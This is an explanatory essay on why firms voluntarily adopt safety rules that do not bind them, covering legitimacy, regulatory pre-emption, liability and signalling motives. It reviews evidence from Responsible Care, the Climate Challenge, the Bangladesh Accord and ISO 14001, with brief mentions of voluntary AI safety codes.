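# Why firms opt into safety frameworks that do not legally apply to them

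## What it means to adopt a safety rule that does not bind you, and four reasons to do it

A firm adopts a safety rule voluntarily when it follows a standard, code or policy that no law obliges it to follow. Chemical manufacturers have run a joint safety programme since the 1980s, the drone maker DJI used software to block flights, though no regulator had required it, and small AI developers have signed a code written for the largest models. Researchers have studied the practice most closely in environmental policy. The political scientist Aseem Prakash reported in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures* (2002) that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had sponsored more than 40 voluntary programmes, the European Union had more than 300 voluntary agreements, and Japan had about 30,000 local ones, many of them between a single firm and a municipality.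 Governments write some voluntary rules, while industry associations, campaign groups and individual firms write others.

An *opt-in* is a firm's public adoption of a safety rule, standard or code that the law does not require it to follow. The adoption must be public because outsiders cannot hold a firm to a standard it follows privately. A rule's *scope* is the set of firms, products or activities that it legally binds or was written to cover, so an opt-in always applies a rule outside its scope.

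A firm can opt in under commercial pressure. Many opt-ins involve a *consensus standard*, a technical standard that industry and experts write together and that binds only where a law or contract makes it binding. One example is ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a firm's environmental effects. Prakash gives the case of Ford requiring its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. Joining can be a business necessity for a supplier that would otherwise lose a customer, but it is still an opt-in because the law does not require it.

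### Three ways of standing outside a rule

In the simplest case, no binding rule exists. A firm writes its own rules, joins an industry scheme, or agrees to a government's request, as AI companies did when they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023.

In other cases, a binding rule exists but does not cover the firm. The firm may fall below a size threshold, make a product that its drafters did not have in mind, or be exempt. The legal scholar Luis Inaraja Vera points out in *Voluntary Regulation* (2025) that lawmakers often leave existing activities out of new mandatory rules, either permanently through a legacy clause ("grandfathering") or for a transitional period. Voluntary programmes can then cover some of these activities. For example, an old factory exempt from a new emissions limit could still promise to meet it.

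A code can also give firms bound by a law a recognised way to comply with it, while letting other firms sign. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does this. Its safety chapter is for developers of *systemic-risk models*, which are advanced enough to carry extra safety duties under the EU AI Act, but developers without such models have signed it too.

A firm's possible motives differ across these situations. If no rule exists, the firm can hope to prevent one. If a rule exists but exempts the firm, the firm has to consider whether lawmakers will extend the rule and whether it will grow past the threshold. A small developer that signs a compliance code cannot prevent the law behind the code, because that law already exists. It might be preparing for duties it expects to have later, or it might want to be listed alongside its larger rivals.

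### Legitimacy and decoupling

The *legitimacy motive* is the wish to look like a proper and responsible member of an industry. The theory behind it comes from a sociology paper, *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Organisations kept adding formal departments, policies and programmes, and the usual explanation was that these coordinate work efficiently, but researchers kept finding that daily work departed from them. Meyer and Rowan offered another explanation. Societies develop shared beliefs about what features a proper organisation has, and an organisation with those features gains trust, money and staff whether or not those features work. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs "myths", meaning prescriptions that people take for granted. For example, once environmental safety has its own professions and laws, organisations need safety rules and departments, and they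 need No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", to avoid charges of negligence.

A rule that a firm adopts for appearance may fit its actual work badly, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations respond by *decoupling*, which means adopting the policy formally and leaving daily practice as it was. They keep their goals vague, keep data on results out of sight, and treat inspection as a formality. Accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because checking them would disturb an arrangement that suits everyone. Meyer and Rowan did not quite equate decoupling with fraud, because they thought that people who publicly commit to a structure also commit to making things work behind the scenes. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall.

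Firms' desire for legitimacy should be strongest where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan compare car manufacturers, whose customers and governments can inspect each car, with schools, which depend on public confidence in their credentials. Firms that make new kinds of robots or AI models are probably more like schools, at least while tests for rare and severe harms remain immature.

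In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that spread conformity through an industry. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from other organisations on which a firm depends. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same standards from one employer to the next. Mimetic pressure leads a firm that is unsure what works to copy a peer it respects. Similarity among firms is weak evidence of these pressures on its own, since firms also converge when they face the same law or the same customers. *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, a review of the later research, criticises studies that treated similarity as the cause of a practice's spread, whereas the original theory treated it as a possible result.

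Prakash put legitimacy first among the motives for joining voluntary programmes and expected it to matter most in polluting industries and in industries with poor compliance records. If the firms with the worst records gain most from a programme's reputation, the programme may attract worse performers, a problem known as *adverse selection*.

### Preparing for a law and pre-empting it

Firms also join when they think a law may be coming, either to prepare for it or to pre-empt it. A firm that *prepares* assumes the law will pass. It adopts the likely requirements early, spreads the cost, and perhaps nudges the final text towards what it already does. A technologically advanced firm may even welcome a strict law because, as Prakash notes, high standards raise the cost of entry for rivals. A firm that *pre-empts* adopts a modest rule so that lawmakers do not pass a stricter one.

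The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how firms pre-empt regulation in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In the model, firms first choose a level of voluntary restraint. Citizens observe it and decide whether to organise, which takes time and money. If they organise, both sides lobby and a binding standard results. If they don't, the voluntary level stands.

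A simplified version shows the logic. Let V(m) be the value to citizens of the mandatory standard they would win, V(s) the value of the voluntary standard, and k the cost of organising. Citizens organise only if

V(m) − V(s) > k.

Firms can therefore prevent a mandatory standard by raising the voluntary one until the gap in value to citizens shrinks to k, the cost of organising. If the mandatory standard is worth 100 to citizens and organising costs 30, a voluntary standard worth 70 is enough. If a campaign group lowers the cost of organising to 10, firms must offer 90. If organising costs more than 100, firms don't need to offer anything. They will make the offer only when it costs them less than the mandatory standard and the lobbying together. Voluntary effort thus depends on a credible threat of regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found supporting evidence in American data showing that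 toxic releases fell more where more people belonged to conservation groups.

In the model, pre-empting a law with a voluntary standard need not leave citizens worse off. Citizens who accept a standard worth 70 do as well as if they had paid 30 to win a law worth 100, and the firms save money. But this holds only if citizens can see what the firms actually do. The simplified version of the model also treats the industry as one actor. In practice, every firm benefits when a law never passes, including those that did nothing to prevent it, so each has a reason to let the others pay for preventing it.

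Other work suggests that the threat of regulation does not always increase voluntary effort. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled regulators, firms and boycotting activists over time and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. In their model, firms restrain themselves even without an active regulator, to prevent or end a boycott. Inaraja Vera warns that the threat of a future mandate sometimes reduces enrolment in voluntary programmes. One plausible reason is that firms prefer to know the final terms before they spend anything.

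*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether pre-emption works on the people firms would have to win over: voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants first said how much they supported a strict government measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about a voluntary programme and rated their support for the measure again. The researchers varied the programme's depth (containers with 70% recycled content, or only 30%) and its breadth (all companies in the industry, or only half).

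Relatively modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company took part. Malhotra (2019), in a summary for general readers, reported simulations in which the side favouring regulation won 68% of the time when firms did nothing, 4% when they adopted a broad and deep programme, and 16% when the programme was broad but shallow. The shallow programme thus gave firms most of the benefit for much less effort. These percentages are outcomes of simulated political contests, in which a modest shift of opinion can change the winner, not changes in individual support. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective and that independent auditors may therefore matter more. The finding also weakens the reassuring interpretation of the Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model, because if people respond mainly to how many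 firms join, a voluntary standard worth far less than 70 might keep the law away.

Later experiments found much smaller effects. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two preregistered studies with over 2,800 Americans. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the usual label for such corporate efforts.) In one study, participants who learned of Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste supported a bottle-deposit law about as much as those who did not. The other study concerned insecticides that harm bees, the issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had recorded their largest effect. Reading materials from a real Walmart campaign raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Two opposing reactions seem to explain why the change was so small. Those who read the materials thought Walmart less likely to oppose regulation,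 which was associated with more support for it, but they also thought the problem was already on its way to being solved, which was associated with less.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample, and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information. Dana and Nadler (2019) found in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that corporate announcements can even increase support for legislation, depending on the respondent's politics.

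The case that firms can pre-empt laws by swaying public opinion therefore looks weak, and very weak for a firm acting alone. The case that they can do so by influencing officials and activists is less affected, because Kim and colleagues tested only the lay public and acknowledge that their results offer little evidence about direct lobbying or activist campaigns. Whether pre-emption works is secondary for the study of motives, since a manager who believes that opting in will hold off a law has a pre-emptive motive even if the belief is wrong.

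Public opinion on AI gives such a manager mixed encouragement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents across seven countries preferred, on average, government to private authority over AI, although Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology firms and respondents in India and South Africa showed no significant preference. Opting in might still reduce support for regulation by building trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that, in most of its models, people who trusted the industry were less supportive of both soft and strong AI regulation. But the 2026 survey found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, so this effect is uncertain at best.

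### Liability

A firm may also adopt a rule to protect itself in court. If an injured person argues that a manufacturer was careless, a manufacturer that followed a recognised framework can reply that it took the precautions its peers consider reasonable. Some laws contain a *safe harbour*, a provision that protects a firm from some liability if it followed a named framework. But adoption also produces records and promises that a claimant may use against the firm. This problem arose with ISO 14001 in the United States. Certification requires an outside audit, and firms wanted lawyer-client confidentiality for the findings in case they were incriminating. The EPA did not grant it, and Prakash gives this as the reason for American firms' lukewarm response. In March 2001, only 1,420 US facilities held the certificate, compared with 6,261 in Japan. How much a framework protects or exposes a firm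 depends on the details of negligence law and statute.

### Signalling to the market

Customers, investors and insurers often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one. The economist Michael Spence analysed a similar problem in the labour market in 1973, and his solution carries over. A *separating signal* is an act that careful firms find worth its cost and careless firms do not, so that it tells observers which is which. It requires that

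cost to a careful firm < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless firm.

Suppose that a safety certificate brings in orders worth $5 million. A careful firm already does most of what the certificate requires and spends $2 million to obtain it. A careless firm would have to spend $8 million rebuilding its processes, so it stays out. Without inspections, however, the careless firm can claim compliance at almost no cost. The $5 million in orders then exceeds what either firm has to spend, so both firms join.

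*Third-party verification*, in which someone other than the firm checks that it does what it adopted, keeps the careless firm's cost high. Prakash reports a ranking of checks from weakest to strongest, starting with internal audits, then audits by managers from the industry association, audits by outsiders whom the firm pays, and audits by outsiders whom someone else pays.

Most real programmes separate careful firms from careless ones imperfectly. If 30 of 100 firms are careful and 90% of them join, the programme has 27 careful members. If checks limit joining to 20% of the careless firms, another 14 join, and the chance that a given member is careful is 27/41, or 66%. If 80% of the careless firms join when there are no checks, they add 56 members and the chance drops to 27/83, or 33%. An observer who knew nothing about membership would have put the chance at 30%, so joining is almost worthless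 as information. Staying out also becomes less informative, because a non-member has an 18% chance of being careful without checks, compared with 5% with them.

Adverse selection can make membership in a safety programme a sign that a firm is careless. If 30% of all firms are careful, and 60% of careful firms join but 90% of careless ones do because they gain more from the badge, then only 22% of members are careful. A sensible customer should then prefer a firm outside the programme.

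A signal also has to be exclusive. Prakash describes the reputation that a programme creates as a *club good*, a benefit that members can share without using it up and that can be withheld from outsiders. A logo or certificate limits the benefit to members. A firm that joins to stand out therefore gains when careless rivals stay away, while a firm that wants to forestall a law needs the whole industry to join.

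### What each motive predicts

Firms that join for different reasons should behave differently before, during and after membership. Anticipating regulation has two rows in the table because firms preparing for a law behave differently from firms trying to prevent one.

| Motive | When the firm joins | How loudly it says so | Whether it accepts checks | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | After respected peers join, or after a scandal | Loudly, in general terms | Prefers self-assessment | When peers leave or the rule loses standing |
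| Preparing for a law | Once a law looks likely | Little need for publicity | Accepts checks like those it expects in the law | When the law replaces the rule, or clearly will not come |
| Pre-empting a law | While lawmakers are debating one | Loudly to officials and activists, stressing how many firms take part | Accepts the least that will satisfy them | When the threat fades |
| Liability | After lawsuits, or when a safe harbour opens | Cautiously, with good records and few promises | Accepts them if findings stay confidential | When its promises expose it more than they protect it |
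| Signalling | When buyers or insurers start asking about safety, ideally before rivals | Loudly to buyers, with specifics | Welcomes demanding ones | When careless rivals join or buyers lose interest |

The timing column is the least helpful for telling the motives apart, because a serious accident can produce a bill, lawsuits, nervous customers and a rush of peers into the same programme, all within a few months. A firm's attitude to checks is more informative. A firm that wants buyers to trust its claims has a reason to pay for scrutiny that a firm seeking general respectability would rather avoid. Departures are rare but may be the most informative. If a firm drops its rule soon after lawmakers lose interest, it appears to have adopted the rule to pre-empt legislation, whatever it announced on joining. Announcements are poor evidence because a firm with any of these motives has reason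 to profess concern for safety.

Firms can have more than one motive, and some motives are not in the table. Prakash mentions managers who simply think a policy is right and firms that save money by adopting one. Participants in an EPA programme on efficient lighting, for example, often earned the equivalent of a 50% return on their investment. Governments sometimes offer convenience as an incentive. The Regulatory Review's *When Should Policymakers Consider Voluntary Regulation?* (2026) describes an American workplace programme that covers one million workers. Employers that adopt its voluntary safety standards are offered fewer government inspections, and some might join for that reason alone.

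### Whether joining predicts safety, and whether it causes it

A customer choosing between two suppliers wants to know whether membership of a programme predicts safer behaviour. A government deciding whether to promote the programme needs to know whether joining causes a firm to behave more safely than it otherwise would, which is harder to establish.

Membership in a safety programme can predict which plants are safer without making them safer. Suppose that plants in a programme average two accidents a year, as they did before joining, while plants outside average six. The members have fewer accidents only because safer plants joined, which researchers call *selection*. Adverse selection, in which less safe plants join, can hide an improvement. If plants averaging eight accidents join and improve to seven while outsiders stay at six, the members still look worse, although the programme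 may have helped them.

Adopting a voluntary safety rule can signal that a firm is careful when careful firms can comply more easily than careless ones. They usually can because they already do what the rule requires. So the better a programme is at identifying safe firms, the less it may change the conduct of those that join.

Prakash recommends comparing adopters with non-adopters, and adopters before and after they join. His evidence on the EPA's 33/50 programme does not quite do either. From February 1991, the agency asked firms to cut releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It contacted nearly 10,000 facilities, and 1,300 agreed. Releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals fell by 15.4% between 1988 and 1990 and by 46.9% between 1990 and 1995. For other chemicals that firms had to report, the fall between 1990 and 1995 was 25.3%.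 Prakash took this as a sign that joining helped.

The contrast over time is smaller than it looks, because one period lasted two years and the other five. The decline was roughly 8% a year before 1990 and 12% a year afterwards. The 17 chemicals might also have fallen faster than the rest without any programme, because the EPA had chosen them partly on the grounds that known techniques could reduce them. Neither comparison separates the 1,300 facilities that agreed from the thousands that did not. Separating them requires records for individual plants, which researchers have used to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme.

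## Responsible Care in the chemical industry: joining compared with plant records

Responsible Care, which covers health, safety and the environment, is a good test of what joining achieves because researchers can compare members with non-members on the same measure. American plants that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases every year since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to the programme.

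### From Bhopal to a code of conduct

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and another followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Canada's chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. Members of the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified their own version in October 1989. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care.

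The association worried about a reputation that all its members shared. King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful manufacturer could therefore suffer for a careless rival's accident. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this spillover harm grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. A programme that protected its members' reputations would produce such a decline, though fading memories of the crisis might also explain some of it.

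This history fits the legitimacy motive. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government regard as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. The association also seems to have wanted to pre-empt regulation. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, write that it acted partly in anticipation of stricter rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, cite an analysis, based on once-confidential association documents, that describes the programme as a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

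The industry's main lobbying association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, so a firm could refuse the programme only by leaving the association. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that belonging to the association before 1990 raised an otherwise average plant's chance of being in Responsible Care from 7% to 40%. Many firms probably adopted the code mainly to stay in the association.

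American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, employee health, distribution, customers' use of the products, and emergency planning with local communities. They prescribed practices but did not set performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox note that a firm could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

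Enforcement was light. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and antitrust law limited its power to impose other penalties.

### Who joined and how fast they improved

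King and Lenox combined the official release reports with employee numbers for 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, using the thresholds above which a firm must report a spill. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in its sector and year, and scored each plant by the difference:

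relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

A plant with a positive score is dirtier than comparable plants. A firm's average score across its plants shows how well it manages them, whether it works in a clean or a dirty branch of the industry.

In 1990, Responsible Care members tended to be large, to concentrate on chemicals and to have names or brands that business students recognised. They also tended to work in dirtier sectors and to be dirtier than other firms in those sectors. Their relative dirtiness is evidence of adverse selection, although it correlated much more weakly with membership (0.08) than firm size (0.30) or the dirtiness of the sector (0.27) did. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join in later years or that clean ones left because of them.

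After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox found that the gap was statistically significant when they compared firms with each other, but not when they compared each firm with itself over time. The second method removes any permanent difference between members and non-members, but it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

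King and Lenox also compared the association's members before and after the programme began. In the firm-level estimates, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. The plant-level estimates show a larger increase for members, though still a smaller one than for non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that the programme had not caused.

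King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that Responsible Care drew outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, the programme may have made the whole industry cleaner while making its members look unimpressive compared with non-members. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

### Separating the programme from its members

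Whether members appear to have improved more than non-members depends on the measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger calculated that toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% among non-members. The difference may not be due to the programme, because members started with higher pollution. King and Lenox had found that dirty firms tend to improve faster in the following year anyway, perhaps because they have cheap improvements left to make.

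To separate the programme's effect from differences between the firms that join and those that don't, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used *instrumental variables*, which change a firm's likelihood of joining but have no other influence on the outcome. In their hypothetical example, local political pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow now has to do some of the work Responsible Care requires anyway, so joining costs it less and becomes more likely. Joining brings all of Dow's plants into the programme, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. If that plant's pollution then changes, the programme is a plausible cause.

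The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey directly to Louisiana, because the pressure in New Jersey would then affect the Louisiana plant by a route other than the programme. It also cannot be used for firms with only one plant. For the full sample, the researchers used other predictors, including whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. Those predictors are easier to doubt, since whatever led a firm to join the association early might also affect its pollution.

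*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners participated in Responsible Care had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase from joining offset nearly four years of reductions.

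The size of that increase is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Members' plants appeared about 20% more polluting for their size before correcting for which firms chose to join, and only 3% to 5% more afterwards, so most of the gap came from differences between the firms rather than from the programme. Neither version of the study found a meaningful reduction, so the evidence that joining failed to reduce pollution is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

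Two effects of membership could explain an increase. King and Lenox suggested that shared membership makes firms harder to tell apart, which reduces pressure on the worst of them. They also suggested that membership might serve as informal insurance, because a firm accused of negligence could point to the codes. A firm with that protection has less to lose from cutting its environmental budget.

### Fewer accidents and fewer inspections

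The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and again used instrumental variables. They estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. The accidents that firms had to report involved at least one death or three hospitalisations, according to the same researchers' *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

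The size of this effect is also uncertain. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching accounts only for observed differences between plants, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. The estimated reduction in process-safety accidents and those involving breaches of the codes was 5.75 per 100 plants, larger than the estimate for all accidents. These results are hard to reconcile unless other accidents increased or the two estimates rest on different records. Still, both methods point to fewer accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

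A plausible reason the programme prevented accidents but not pollution is that firms had more to gain from preventing accidents. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment, kills its own workers and brings publicity that harms the rest of the industry, so managers have reason to use what they learn from other members. Routine emissions are less visible and mostly harm people outside the firm. If this is right, shared codes work best where firms already want the result but lack the knowledge or organisation to achieve it.

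Participants also received lighter treatment from government. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) examined inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. They focused on planned inspections because, unlike inspections that follow an accident or complaint, these are not triggered by a plant's current performance. Participants had fewer planned inspections than non-participants, and possibly more lenient ones, but they were no less likely to be inspected overall.

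Firms did not necessarily join to avoid inspectors, since they may have discovered that benefit only after joining. If members had fewer accidents, the agency's inspectors had good reason to spend their time elsewhere. But membership would have been a poor guide for environmental inspectors, because members' plants polluted more.

### What outside certification added

In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary peer review to check members' claims. Reviewers looked only at whether a firm had suitable management systems, and did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law.

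A larger reform followed in 2002. By then, much of the originally voluntary programme had become a legal duty. Vidovic and colleagues report that laws and regulations covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. If the industry had hoped to avoid regulation, it had largely failed. Some companies had also begun to distance themselves from a programme that no longer set them apart.

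The Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at the university where Lenox then worked, reported the findings on members' pollution in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the article, the industry said that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, the association also required every member to hire independent, accredited auditors to certify its management system. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

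Two studies tested whether third-party certification reduced members' emissions or accidents. Both compared the change among members after 2005 with the change among other chemical plants over the same period, so if both groups cut emissions by 10%, the estimated effect is zero. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used records from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

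These results concern the value of adding audits to an existing programme, so they do not contradict the earlier finding on accidents. They may also miss some improvement, because members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming and some may have prepared before 2005, while others had no audit until 2007. Even so, a large change in behaviour ought to show up in five years of data.

The most likely explanation is that auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting goals, measuring progress and correcting mistakes, but the firm chose its own goals. An auditor could confirm that a plant had a procedure for reviewing its emissions without finding that the emissions were high. A paperwork audit may be no harder for a careless firm to pass than for a careful one, so passing does little to show which firms are careful.

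### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

American electric utilities had a clearer reason to pre-empt the law. In 1993 President Clinton promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration considered a system of tradable emission limits. The utilities instead negotiated a voluntary programme with the Department of Energy, the Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000. Each participant set its own commitment, reported on it annually, and faced no penalty for missing it or leaving the programme.

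The department told utilities on its website that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". It also suggested that they might be able to count their reductions towards a later legal requirement. A utility could therefore join the agreement both to try to prevent a law and to prepare for one.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large investor-owned utilities. Sixty-two signed a voluntary environmental agreement at its official launch in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 stayed out. The early joiners were more likely to belong to the industry's trade association and to be among the largest sellers in their states. They also spent more on regulatory proceedings, had invested more in controlling air pollution, and operated in states whose members of Congress voted for more environmental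 measures. The late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than either of the other groups.

These patterns suggest that utilities joined for different reasons. Those under political pressure had the most to gain from forestalling a law, and they helped to write the programme. Later, staying out became embarrassing. Nine months after the launch, a campaign group listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. For such a utility, signing was an easy way to look respectable. Local membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, did not predict which utilities joined, which also suggests that they were trying to satisfy officials more than environmentalists.

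Participants as a whole did no better on carbon dioxide than non-participants. Early joiners did better. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the early joiners' relative decrease at 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for all participants. But in their worked example, a utility's emissions fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a drop of 70%, so the size of the difference is unclear.

It is also unclear whether joining caused it. The model compares emission rates during the programme, adjusting for fuel and the age of equipment, but does not account for each utility's rate before it joined, so utilities that were already cleaner in 1994 could look like successes. The model also uses state politics to predict who would join early, but a green state might push a utility to cut emissions whether or not it had joined. The study is therefore better evidence about which utilities join than about the effect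 of joining.

Early joiners had a reason to tolerate late joiners who did little, because expelling them would have reduced the broad participation that proved so persuasive in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. But tolerating them left outsiders with a list of signatories that mixed utilities making real investments with those that had only signed.

### Entry tests and binding promises

A programme can avoid adverse selection by admitting only good performers. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which offer employers fewer workplace inspections, admit only those with comprehensive safety management and low injury rates. A member's low injury rate is therefore not evidence that the scheme made it safer, since it needed that rate to join. Membership can still help jobseekers identify safer employers, as long as the admission test is accurate.

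Critics doubt that the scheme works as designed, see a good deal of public relations in it, and do not think it could replace regulation. Because employers keep their own injury records, they can meet the entry threshold by recording fewer injuries as well as by preventing them. A test strict enough to exclude dangerous workplaces also excludes the ones with the most to improve.

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,129 people, many of whom made clothes for foreign brands. Companies and campaigners then set up two five-year programmes to make garment factories safer, so firms could choose between a stricter promise and a looser one. The Accord on Building and Fire Safety contained binding commitments and gave trade unions a formal role. The Alliance for Worker Safety in Bangladesh was less stringent.

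Ahlquist and Mosley (2021), in *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives*, used American customs records to identify the firms that imported clothes from Bangladesh and so could have joined. Research on opt-ins often lacks this information, because lists of signatories are public but nobody keeps a list of firms that declined. Retailers and consumer brands were more likely to join one of the programmes than firms unknown to the public. Companies with publicly traded owners and those that imported more from Bangladesh were also more likely to join. Firms headquartered in the United States were less likely to join, and the difference was greatest for the Accord.

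The results are consistent with firms joining to protect their reputations, since a firm without a famous name has less to lose from a scandal. Ahlquist and Mosley attribute American firms' reluctance partly to corporate culture. Fear of being held to a binding promise may also have contributed, in which case concern about liability, which can lead firms to join, would have deterred them. The study examines who joined, not whether factories became safer. It does show a limit on what the programmes could achieve, because Ahlquist and Mosley could trace only a minority of American clothing imports from Bangladesh to signatories.

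An audit does not guarantee that a factory is safe. Inspectors audited the Tazreen Fashion factory in Bangladesh a few weeks before a fire there killed at least 117 people in November 2012.

### ISO 14001 and what made a difference

Some of the best evidence that joining can be associated with lower pollution comes from studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Vidovic and colleagues' review identifies Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) as the most systematic comparisons of certified and uncertified facilities over time. Using different methods, both studies found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Russo (2009) found that early adopters had lower emissions, and that emissions fell further the longer a facility stayed certified. King and colleagues (2005), however, found that certification indicated work on the management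 system but was not associated with lower emissions.

ISO 14001 requires outside audits, which the original Responsible Care did not, but this can't fully explain their different results. The chemical industry modelled its 2005 certification on ISO 14001 and saw no detectable benefit. Some of ISO 14001's apparent benefit may be selection, because a company can seek a certificate for one facility at a time, and managers who volunteer for an audit may already be planning to improve. The chemical association imposed audits on every member. Certification may also achieve more where it leads a facility to build its first management system, and chemical firms had already been working on theirs for 15 years when the audits began.

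The table separates the evidence on who joined each programme from the evidence on what joining changed.

| Programme | Who joined | What joining changed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | Large firms, firms in dirty sectors and, to a lesser extent, firms dirtier than their peers | No reduction in pollution and possibly an increase; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, after certification | Firms in the trade association, as before | Adding audits had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents |
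| Climate Challenge | Politically exposed utilities first, then some that had invested little | Nothing detectable overall; the early joiners' better results may reflect selection |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Workplaces with low recorded injury rates | Hard to separate from the entry test |
| Bangladesh Accord and Alliance | Consumer brands, publicly traded firms and large importers | Ahlquist and Mosley did not test this |
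| ISO 14001 | Facilities whose managers sought an audit | Larger emission cuts in the most systematic studies, though not in all |

King and Lenox thought Responsible Care lacked sanctions from informed outsiders, and they contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body. Rees (1994) judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Nuclear operators already answered to a federal regulator, so their case is only a comparison, but the regulator also gave members a reason to heed the institute's criticism. The institute twice shared its assessment of a member with the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

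In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later described two features of effective programmes: pressure from campaign groups or a threat of government regulation, and clear, impartial evaluation of whether members comply. Responsible Care added outside auditors in 2005, but they certified plants' systems for managing pollution, not the amount plants emitted.

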